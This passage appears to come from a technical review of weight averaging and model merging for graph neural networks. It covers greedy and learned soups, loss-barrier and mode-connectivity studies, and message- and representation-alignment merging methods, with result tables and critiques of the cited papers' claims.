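The soup of GCNs scored 83.52% on Cora, against 82.39% for ordinary GCNs with the same architecture, and 69.45% against 68.53% on ogbn-arxiv. Jaiswal and colleagues tested six architectures on four graphs, and the soup was better in all 24 cases, by 0.06 to 1.38 points and by 0.73 on average. A soup of 2-layer GCNs also beat all eleven modified networks at every depth on the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and PubMed.

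### Training on parts of a graph

Large graphs may not fit in one processor's memory, so Jaiswal and colleagues also trained ingredients on parts of the graph. In sampling, each training step uses a random selection of neighbours, edges or nodes. In partitioning, an algorithm first cuts the graph into clusters with many edges inside them and few between them, and each training step uses a few random clusters joined together. Each ingredient can still be trained on the whole graph over many steps, but the ingredients are trained on different parts at different times.

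On ogbn-arxiv, ordinary GraphSAGE networks had a mean score of 71.55%, an output ensemble of 30 of them scored 71.58%, and the soup with sampled neighbours scored 72.83%. But the type of sampling mattered more than the souping. The soup with sampled edges scored 70.45% and the soup that sampled nodes layer by layer scored 68.30%, both below a single GraphSAGE network. On ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million products, these two soups scored more than 5 points below a single GraphSAGE network.

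Sampling also lowered the memory needed for each ingredient. On ogbn-products, a GraphSAGE network that used 40 neighbours per node scored 79.5% and needed 416 MB for its intermediate results. Ingredients that used 10 neighbours needed 370 MB each, and their soup scored 80.42%. But each ingredient trained only about 1.2 times as fast as the 40-neighbour network, so training dozens of them takes far more computing in total.

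In another experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues mixed the ingredients every 100 passes through the data instead of only at the end. The final soup was 0.745 points worse. They suggest that repeated mixing makes the ingredients too similar, which would fit Ghyselincks and colleagues' finding that networks with too much shared training gain little from averaging. The test covers one architecture on one graph.

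### How much of the gain comes from selection

*Graph Ladling* compares its soups with the mean of 30 ordinary runs, but a researcher who has trained 50 networks would normally keep the one that does best on the validation set. Wortsman and colleagues used the network chosen this way as their baseline for CLIP. Part of the gain in *Graph Ladling* may therefore come from choosing good networks rather than from averaging them.

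The results for different numbers of ingredients give a rough idea of how large this part could be. On ogbn-arxiv, ordinary networks trained with partitioning scored 71.29% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If their scores follow a bell curve, it is possible to calculate how good the best of several runs should be:

| Number of ingredients | Partition soup (%) | Expected best of as many ordinary runs (%) |
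|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.43 | 71.97 |
| 20 | 71.69 | 72.11 |
| 30 | 72.35 | 72.19 |
| 50 | 72.39 | 72.28 |
| 100 | 72.81 | 72.39 |

The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of selection, because it assumes that the researcher can pick the best network by its test score. The ingredients also used varied settings, so their scores may have spread differently. Still, a soup of ten networks was only 0.14 points above an average single run, and much of the improvement from adding ingredients is about what picking the best of a larger number of networks would give.

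The ensemble results are also odd. An ensemble of 30 GraphSAGE networks gained just 0.03 points over a single one on ogbn-arxiv, which suggests that the 30 networks made nearly the same errors. It is hard to see how a soup that works by cancelling errors could gain 1.28 points. However, the soup had more members than the ensemble, with more varied settings, and its recipe used validation data to mix them. An ensemble of the soup's own ingredients would have been a better comparison, but *Graph Ladling* does not include one.

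Results on the small citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are also uncertain, because these graphs usually come with one fixed split into training, validation and test nodes. Lell and Scherp (2023), in *The Split Matters*, call such splits biased. They found that methods for reaching flat regions of the loss landscape, including weight averaging, could improve graph networks by over 2 points when the split was random. Gains on the fixed splits may therefore be a poor guide to gains on other splits.

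### What an accepted ingredient proves

Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that graph networks trained from the same random weights lie in the same basin. The greedy search cannot establish this, because it tries every α from 0 to 1 and accepts a mixture that scores at least as high as the current soup. At one end of that range the mixture is the current soup, so it always passes. A mixture with 1% of the new network will often pass too, even if that network lies in a different basin.

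The one-weight loss (θ² − 1)² shows why. Suppose the soup is in the valley at θ = −1 and the new network is in the one at θ = +1. With α = 0.01 the mixture is at θ = −0.98, where the loss is only 0.0016. Such a small increase may not change any predicted label, so the search could accept the network even though the two lie in different valleys. Acceptance would be good evidence that they share a valley only if α were well away from 0 and 1.

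### Learning the mixture

Zuber, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Soups for Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the search over α with gradient descent. Their method, Learned Souping, is close to the per-layer learned soup that Wortsman and colleagues tried on CLIP:

W_soup^l = Σ_i α_i^l W_i^l

W_i^l contains the weights of ingredient i in layer l, and α_i^l is the ingredient's coefficient in that layer. With 50 ingredients and four layers, the method learns 200 coefficients from the validation nodes.

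The formula does not require a layer's coefficients to add up to 1. If they added up to 0.8, the soup would be a shrunken average and not a true one. However, Zuber and colleagues mention a softmax when they discuss their results. A softmax computes each coefficient from an unrestricted number a_i as

α_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

so the coefficients are always positive and add up to 1. They probably used this version, as Wortsman and colleagues did.

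The softmax has a drawback when some ingredients are bad. If g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to α_i, the slope with respect to a_i is

α_i · (g_i − Σ_j α_j g_j)

The push on an ingredient's coefficient is proportional to the coefficient itself. When a bad ingredient's coefficient falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the push becomes about a hundred times weaker, and the coefficient never reaches 0. But the greedy search can leave the ingredient out.

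Partition Learned Souping is a version of Learned Souping that needs fewer computing resources on large graphs. It cuts the graph into K parts, picks R of them at random for each training step, restores the edges between the chosen parts, and measures the loss only on the validation nodes inside them. With K = 32 and R = 8, there are over ten million possible combinations, so a combination rarely repeats. With R = 1, the method never uses the edges between parts, and accuracy can fall by 2 to 3 points.

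### The uniform soup as a test of the basin

Zuber and colleagues trained 50 ingredients from shared random weights for each soup and averaged the results over four soups. They used three architectures: GCN, GraphSAGE, and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much attention each node should pay to each neighbour. Two of their graphs, Flickr and Reddit, connect images and forum posts. These are the test accuracies in percent:

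| Network | Graph | Mean ingredient | Uniform soup | Greedy interpolation | Learned soup | Partition learned soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Flickr | 51.34 | 51.51 | 52.25 | 51.95 | 51.56 |
| GCN | ogbn-arxiv | 70.06 | 57.65 | 70.64 | 65.17 | 62.32 |
| GCN | Reddit | 92.85 | 92.91 | 93.14 | 93.20 | 93.10 |
| GCN | ogbn-products | 73.93 | 74.12 | 74.61 | 74.72 | 74.69 |
| GAT | Flickr | 54.00 | 44.01 | 54.53 | 50.85 | 49.43 |
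| GAT | ogbn-arxiv | 70.37 | 70.32 | 70.57 | 70.63 | 70.63 |
| GAT | Reddit | 95.49 | 96.90 | 95.63 | 96.81 | 96.82 |
| GAT | ogbn-products | 78.54 | 78.22 | 78.74 | 78.82 | 78.84 |
| GraphSAGE | Flickr | 52.85 | 52.72 | 53.08 | 52.74 | 52.74 |
| GraphSAGE | ogbn-arxiv | 70.54 | 69.57 | 71.09 | 70.23 | 70.37 |
| GraphSAGE | Reddit | 96.45 | 96.48 | 96.49 | 96.50 | 96.52 |
| GraphSAGE | ogbn-products | 79.33 | 79.76 | 79.57 | 79.78 | 79.75 |

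The uniform soup column is the most useful for judging whether the ingredients lie in the same loss basin, because this soup gives all 50 ingredients the same weight and does not use validation data. In 10 of the 12 cases, it was better than the mean ingredient or within about 1 point of it. This is a surprisingly good result for networks that share only their random starting weights.

In the other two cases, GCN on ogbn-arxiv and GAT on Flickr, the uniform soup lost 10 to 12 points. If all 50 ingredients lay in one convex region of low loss, their average would too, so in these two cases they do not share such a region. The ten good results are weaker evidence that the ingredients there do share one, because a uniform soup tests only the average of the 50 networks and not the lines between pairs of them.

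*Graph Ladling* reported a clear gain for GCN on ogbn-arxiv. Zuber and colleagues found that greedy interpolation often discarded every ingredient there except the best one, so the 70.64% it reached is mostly the score of a well-chosen single network. The two studies may have used GCNs of different sizes, so the earlier gain may have come about differently, but the result shows that a greedy soup can look successful when averaging fails badly.

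Selection could also account for the other greedy results. In all 12 cases, greedy interpolation scored between 0.7 and 2.3 standard deviations above the mean ingredient. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean.

GAT on Reddit is the one clear case where averaging beats every ingredient. The 50 ingredients scored 95.49% with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the uniform soup, which averages their weights equally, scored 96.90%, removing almost a third of the errors. Greedy interpolation missed nearly all of this gain, scoring 1.27 points below the uniform soup. Zuber and colleagues think that the recipes guided by validation data overfitted it. This could explain why the learned soup scored 0.09 points below the uniform one, but it is a less convincing explanation for the greedy result, because Reddit has about 23,000 validation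 nodes. The greedy search, which adds one network at a time, may have got stuck.

Zuber and colleagues say that learned soups do worst when ingredient quality varies a lot, but that can't fully explain the failures. The GCNs on Flickr varied as much as those on ogbn-arxiv, with a standard deviation of 0.60, but their uniform soup was slightly better than the mean ingredient.

The learned soup beat greedy interpolation in 7 of the 12 cases, by no more than about 0.2 points except for GAT on Reddit. Where the uniform soup failed, the learned soup recovered only part of the drop and still scored well below the ingredients' mean. Learned soups are also a less direct test than uniform ones of whether the ingredients share a basin, because separate coefficients for each layer allow mixtures off the straight line between any two ingredients. For example, a soup could take most of its first layer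 from one network and most of its second from another.

### Speed and memory

Greedy interpolation is slow because it runs the network on the whole graph for every mixture it tests. For GraphSAGE on ogbn-products, it took 523 seconds, compared with 33 for Learned Souping, 21 for Partition Learned Souping and 6 for the uniform soup. The partition method was 24.5 times as fast as greedy interpolation and used 76% less memory. Learned Souping without partitions used the most memory in all 12 cases because it needs every ingredient and the whole graph in memory at once.

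The time saved is small in absolute terms. The slowest greedy search took about 12 minutes, and all the methods need 50 trained networks first. Zuber and colleagues also found that small departures from the best settings for Learned Souping, such as its learning rate, changed accuracy a lot, so a user may have to run it several times.

### Distribution shift and different training data

In *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Liu, Li and colleagues tested soups of ten graph networks on data that differ from the training data. The networks in each soup shared their starting weights, and greedy selection beat the uniform soup on every dataset. The researchers applied Ramé and colleagues' weight averaging to CIGA, a method that learns which part of a graph determines its label. This raised the average score over nine realistic datasets from 60.17 to 62.64.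 Most of the gain came from a graph version of ColoredMNIST, where the score rose from 10.44 to 27.60 with a standard deviation of 13. On the other eight datasets, the soup averaged 67.0, compared with 66.4 for a single network and 68.7 for an output ensemble.

Their own method makes the ingredients more diverse by dropping random edges from the training graphs and penalising networks that pick the same part of a graph. On those eight datasets, the resulting soup averaged 68.1, and an ensemble built with the same ideas averaged 70.0. As with image classifiers, diversity helped the soup, but the ensemble benefited more from it.

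Graph networks fine-tuned on different data are hard to average, as some language models were. In *GFFMERGE*, Verma, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied graph networks whose nodes are atoms and which predict the forces between them. They fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained network, M3GNet, on different molecules. Averaging the weights of the aspirin and uracil copies gave a force error of 1.79 kcal/mol/Å, twice the 0.90 of a network fine-tuned on both molecules together. For two forms of a solid battery material, averaging gave an error of 51.79 eV/Å, against 0.44 for joint fine-tuning.

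Their alternative uses data to calculate each layer's weights instead of averaging them. Let Z_i be the inputs that a layer of specialist i receives on its own data, and G_i the outputs it produces. The merged weights are those that reproduce all the outputs with the smallest squared error:

W = (Σ_i Z_iᵀ Z_i)^(−1) · Σ_i Z_iᵀ G_i

Suppose each specialist has one weight. Specialist A has weight 1 and typically receives an input of 3, while B has weight 3 and typically receives an input of 1. The formula gives (9 · 1 + 1 · 3) / 10 = 1.2, whereas the plain average is 2. A counts for more because the same change in weight would cause a larger error with its larger inputs. Merging with this formula, followed by brief further training of the last layers, reduced the force error for aspirin and uracil to 1.01.

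Verma and colleagues also merged pairs of GCNs trained from scratch on different classes of the same graph. The separate networks scored 90.49% on average on their own classes, the plain average of their weights scored 65.37%, and the calculated weights scored 88.94% without further training.

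## Whether graph neural networks share a basin

Jaiswal and colleagues concluded from their soups that graph networks trained separately from the same random weights "organically lie in the same basin of the error landscape". The accuracy of greedy soups is weak evidence for this. A more direct check is to measure the loss along the straight line between two trained networks, as Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did in *Unveiling Mode Connectivity in Graph Neural Networks*.

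### Straight and curved lines

Li and colleagues trained GCNs to classify the nodes of 12 graphs. They trained pairs of networks on the same graph, changing only one setting within each pair, such as the random starting weights or the order of the data. They then measured loss and accuracy along the line between the two networks' weights, and repeated each experiment three times.

On Cora and Citeseer, the loss rose only slightly along the line. It rose sharply and accuracy collapsed on Coauthor-CS, which links researchers who have written papers together, and on Squirrel, which links Wikipedia pages that the network must classify by traffic. Li and colleagues plot these curves without stating the size of the barriers, so the barriers are hard to compare with those of image classifiers.

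They also looked for a curved path between the same networks, using a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(α) = (1−α)² θ_a + 2α(1−α) θ + α² θ_b

The ends θ_a and θ_b are the trained networks, and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. Training adjusts θ to keep the loss low along the whole curve. For the circular valley (x² + y² − 1)², with ends at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), setting θ = (0, 2) gives a curve on which the loss never exceeds 0.0625, while on the straight line between the ends it reaches 1. On most of the 12 graphs, such curves avoided the barrier.

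Image classifiers trained from different random weights also have large barriers on the straight line between them and low-loss curves around those barriers. Li and colleagues' comparison is therefore misleading, because they present this pattern as a difference from image classifiers, for which they describe low-loss straight lines as common. The small barriers on Cora and Citeseer are more unusual. These two graphs may be easy enough that the starting weights hardly matter, as with LeNet on MNIST.

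They also did not describe reordering the units of one network before measuring along the line between the two, so part of each barrier may come from the order of the units. But that would not explain why the barrier is so much worse on Squirrel than on Cora, since training shuffles the units on both.

GraphSAGE and GAT had barriers similar to those of the GCN, but removing message passing altogether changed the barriers a lot. Li and colleagues therefore examined the graphs themselves.

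### What the graph does to the barrier

To vary one property at a time, they generated random graphs with two classes of nodes. The features of each node scatter around the average for its class, with a spread of σ. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability p_in, and two nodes of different classes with probability p_out. The density is p_in + p_out, and the homophily, which is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class, is

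h = p_in / (p_in + p_out)

With p_in = 0.08 and p_out = 0.02, the homophily is 0.8. At a homophily of 0.5, the classes of a node's neighbours give no information about its own class.

Barriers were lower on denser graphs and on graphs whose classes had clearly different features. They were also lower when homophily was very high or very low than when it was moderate. The real graphs roughly fit this pattern, since Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed have high homophily and low barriers. But these properties all make the nodes easier to classify, so the barriers may depend on how hard the task is rather than on graph structure itself.

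Li and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the barrier. It uses the spectral gap Δ, which measures how fast message passing evens out differences between nodes. In the three-node chain from the discussion of over-smoothing, the difference between the two ends halved with every layer, so the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. With a gap of 1, a single round of averaging would remove all differences. The limit is proportional to

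‖X‖ · [ 1 − Δ + C_2 √(log n / d_min) ]

where ‖X‖ is the size of the node features, n the number of nodes, d_min the smallest number of neighbours any node has, and C_2 a constant. A larger gap or a denser graph lowers the limit. The full version also multiplies by the distance between the two networks' weights in each layer, so runs that stay close together have a lower limit.

For the random two-class graphs, they give a limit in terms of homophily, proportional to

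σ √(d log n) · [ C_2 √(log n / d_min) − (h − ½)² (p_in + p_out) / C_1 ]

where d is the number of features per node and C_1 is another constant. This agrees with all three measurements. It falls as the density rises, as σ shrinks and as h moves away from ½.

However, the two formulas conflict on the effect of homophily. In a large graph of this kind with equal classes, one round of averaging over neighbours multiplies the difference between the classes by 2h − 1, so the spectral gap is 1 − |2h − 1|. The gap is 1 at h = 0.5 and 0.2 at h = 0.9. The first formula therefore implies that the limit is lowest at medium homophily, where the measured barriers were highest. The bracket in the second formula can also become negative on a dense graph with strong homophily, although a barrier is never below zero. The paper refers to proofs but does not include them, so readers cannot check how one result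 leads to the other.

Even a correct upper limit on the barrier could not show that a barrier exists, because the barrier could be zero however high the limit is. The measurements on random graphs are better evidence that homophily matters than the theory is.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two papers mostly describe different conditions. Jaiswal and colleagues gave all their ingredients the same random starting weights. Li and colleagues included runs with different starting weights. They also varied the data order, but they give no separate results for runs that share their starting weights. The barriers they found on Squirrel and Coauthor-CS therefore do not contradict the claim about a shared basin.

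The uniform soups of Zuber and colleagues are a closer test, because their ingredients did share random starting weights. Most of these soups performed about as well as their ingredients, but two performed far worse, so the claim is false in general.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested soups on four graphs with low homophily, where there is less theoretical reason to expect trouble than on graphs with intermediate homophily. Three of them link university web pages (Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell), and the fourth, Actor, links actors. Soups of 50 networks beat an ordinary network of the same type by 1.26, 1.70, 1.74 and 0.41 points. On the three web graphs, the soups' scores had standard deviations of 2.8 to 4.8 points, and the greedy recipe's gains could again have come from selection alone.

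Starting from the same random weights might do more to keep graph networks in one basin than it does for image classifiers, plausibly because graph networks can train with less noise. A small graph fits in memory, so each training step can use all the labelled nodes instead of a random batch. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, may then be the only source of noise. Without it, two runs with the same starting weights and settings would be practically identical. If this is the explanation, barriers should grow when the ingredients train on random parts of a large graph.

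Repeating the branching experiment on Li and colleagues' 12 graphs would settle most of this. Researchers could train some pairs of networks from the same random weights, with different dropout and data order, and other pairs from different random weights, then measure the barrier for both. Squirrel and Coauthor-CS would be the most informative graphs. If the barrier disappears there for pairs with the same starting weights, that would support the claim of a shared basin. If it remains, splitting the runs later would show how much shared training graph networks need. For pairs with different starting weights, reordering the units and measuring again would show how much of the barrier comes from the order alone.

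### Aligning the messages

Several groups have tried to merge graph networks that do not share starting weights. Their goal, unlike that of a soup, is a merged network that keeps the skills of two networks trained on different data.

*Deep Graph Mating* (Jing, Hong and Tao, 2024) introduced the first such method. It runs both networks once on the graph, without labels, and records the combined message that each node receives from its neighbours in every layer. It then reorders the units of one network so that its messages match the other's as closely as possible, and averages the weights. Git Re-Basin's weight matching also pairs units, but it compares only weights, so it ignores the graph.

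They argue that graph networks are more sensitive to mismatched weights than image classifiers. If an error ε changes the weights W, the output of node i changes by about

σ′(Σ_j W X_j) · Σ_j ε X_j

where the sums run over the neighbours j, X_j are their features and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. A node with many neighbours has a larger sum and so a larger change. But its correct signal, Σ_j W X_j, grows in the same way, so the error need not be larger relative to the signal. Image classifiers also add up contributions from neighbouring pixels. The formula therefore does not establish that graph networks are more fragile.

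Averaging also weakened the signals, as it does in other networks. Jing and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring nodes have similar representations. Sixty ingredients trained on parts of ogbn-products had energies of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, while the averaged networks had energies between 0.42 and 0.49. Over-smoothing adds to the usual variance collapse. Their correction applies the same kind of rescaling as REPAIR to the messages, and one layer of it is usually enough.

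For the main tests, Jing and colleagues split each dataset in two. One part contained 20% of the examples with odd-numbered labels and 80% of those with even-numbered labels, and the other part contained the rest. They trained each ingredient on one part. The table gives the mean accuracy over both parts, in percent. ModelNet40 is a collection of 3D shapes, which the network treats as graphs of points.

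| | ogbn-arxiv (GCN) | ogbn-products (GraphSAGE) | ModelNet40 (DGCNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker ingredient | 63.5 | 76.5 | 86.6 |
| Stronger ingredient | 70.1 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Plain average | 39.2 | 65.6 | 43.1 |
| Weight matching | 59.5 | 56.0 | 60.1 |
| Message alignment | 62.4 | 73.9 | 82.1 |
| Message alignment and rescaling | 65.1 | 75.8 | 87.5 |
| New network trained to imitate both | 69.2 | 78.7 | 92.7 |

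Message alignment is much better than plain averaging or weight matching. But in all three cases, the stronger ingredient does better overall on the two parts than the merged network, and on ogbn-products the weaker one does too. The merged network's scores on the two parts are closer together. On ogbn-arxiv, it scores 66.45% and 63.82%, while the stronger ingredient scores 65.64% and 74.64%.

### Aligning the node representations

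Garg, Thakre and Ranu (2025), in *GnnMerge*, choose the merged weights so that each layer gives every node about the same representation as the original networks gave it, without reordering any units. Matching whole networks this way would require a new training run, because each layer's input depends on all the layers before it. Garg and colleagues instead feed each merged layer the inputs that the original networks' own layers receive. Each layer can then be solved independently, and the least-squares formula that Verma and colleagues later used for force predictions gives its weights directly.

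The simplification is exact for a network with one layer. In deeper networks, small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, but graph networks rarely have more than three layers.

In one common setting, the formula is closer to a plain soup than it looks. If both networks process the same graph, their first layers receive identical inputs Z, and the formula reduces to

W = (2 ZᵀZ)^(−1) · Zᵀ(Z W_1 + Z W_2) = ½(W_1 + W_2)

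The first layer is then an ordinary average (provided ZᵀZ is invertible), so any advantage over a soup must come from the later layers.

Garg and colleagues also tried existing merging methods on the pairs of GCNs trained on different classes, where the calculated weights came within 1.6 points of the original networks' average of 90.49%. These are the averages for the other methods over six graphs:

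| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Git Re-Basin | 53.39 |
| Plain average | 65.37 |
| Permute, a reordering method based on Entezari and colleagues' work | 74.27 |
| ZipIt!, which merges only some layers | 75.16 |
| Surgery, which adds small correcting layers | 78.01 |

Git Re-Basin did worse than no alignment, mainly because it favoured one of the two networks. It scored 76.6% on the first network's classes and 30.2% on the second's.

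The calculated weights worked better on some graphs than on others. On a graph of photography products from Amazon, the merged network matched both originals to two decimal places. On ogbn-arxiv, it scored 77.47% and 73.02%, while the originals scored 80.85% and 82.51%, a drop of more than nine points in the second case.

However, the method takes little time and memory. Verma and colleagues used it to merge networks for MAG240M and Papers100M, two graphs with more than 100 million nodes each. Merging took less than eight minutes and about 2 GB of memory, whereas training one network on both graphs would need 650 GB, or over five days if the computer read the data from disk.

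### Merging different architectures

Averaging requires that both networks have the same architecture. Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, get around this by first rewriting the layers of each network in a common form. Every layer becomes a weighted mixture of five operations, namely the node's own features and four ways to combine its neighbours' features (a GCN-style weighted sum, a plain sum, a mean, and attention). The method then has four further steps, none of which needs labels or training:

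1. Pair the layers of the two networks whose outputs are most similar, keeping them in order.
2. Rotate the representations of one network so that they lie as close as possible to those of the other.
3. Average the weights, with shares based on how confident each network is in its predictions, and fit the mixture of operations by regression.
4. Rescale the messages, as in *Deep Graph Mating*.

Rotating a network's representations, unlike reordering its units, generally changes the function it computes, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. The rotated network therefore only approximates the original, even before averaging.

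Bhattacharya and colleagues measure retention, the merged network's accuracy on the kind of nodes an ingredient specialised in, divided by that ingredient's own accuracy on those nodes. The table gives the lower of the two retentions, in percent, for networks 64 units wide. GIN is a graph network that sums the features of a node and its neighbours, then passes the sum through a small neural network.

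| Ingredients | Layers | Cora | Citeseer | Actor | Amazon-Ratings | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN and GAT | 2 and 2 | 89 | 73 | 96 | 92 | 93 |
| GCN and GAT | 3 and 2 | 68 | 54 | 83 | 96 | 82 |
| GCN and GIN | 2 and 2 | 90 | 88 | 95 | 71 | 73 |
| GCN and GIN | 2 and 3 | 37 | 49 | 65 | 76 | 68 |

Merging works best when both networks have two layers and worst when a GIN has a different depth from its partner. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that retention is higher on graphs with low homophily, such as Actor, and suggest that alignment errors spread less there. A simpler explanation is that the ingredients were weak. In Jaiswal and colleagues' results, an ordinary GCN scores 25.46% on Actor. Guessing among its five classes would give about 20%, so a merged network that guessed at random would retain about 79% of the GCN's accuracy.

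The results on ogbn-arxiv may also look better than they should because the ingredients were weak. For three pairs of architectures, output ensembles of the two ingredients scored only 46% to 49%, while ordinary GCNs score about 70%. The merged networks scored 48%, 48% and 33%, and ran 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as the two ingredients together.

For ingredients with the same architecture, this method retained 91% and 90% of their accuracy on average, and message alignment retained 92% and 93%. Rescaling the messages lowered message alignment's figures to 86% and 85%, although Jing and colleagues had found that it helped. *GnnMerge* retained 81% and 74%, far below the 98% implied by the averages in its own paper. That paper merged networks trained on entirely different classes, whereas here each ingredient was trained on every class, in different proportions. The ranking of these methods therefore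 seems to depend heavily on how researchers divide the data.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also plotted the loss of mixtures of an aligned GCN and GIN on Citeseer. The equal mixture had a much higher loss than the one their method chose, so averaging these two networks equally would have been a poor choice even after alignment.

### Soups of pre-trained graph networks

Pre-training removed the barriers between many image classifiers, and it may do the same for graph networks. The evidence so far comes mostly from copies fine-tuned on different data. Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of Orb, which, like M3GNet, is a pre-trained network that predicts forces between atoms. In 12 combinations of two to five molecules or materials, the averaged network had a force error 3.4 to 6.6 times that of one copy fine-tuned on all the data.

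*G-Merging* also reports that plain weight averaging works poorly for pre-trained graph networks fine-tuned on different tasks. Its method combines the weights roughly, then trains a small module for each task and sends each graph to the modules that suit it. *Out-of-Distribution Graph Models Merging* (2026) likewise uses a mixture of experts and further fine-tuning to combine networks pre-trained on different kinds of graphs.

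These failures do not show whether the fine-tuned copies lie in different basins, because copies trained for different tasks can interfere with each other when averaged, even if there is no loss barrier between them on either task. A fairer test would average several copies of M3GNet or Orb fine-tuned on the same molecule with different seeds and learning rates, as Wortsman and colleagues did with copies of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet.
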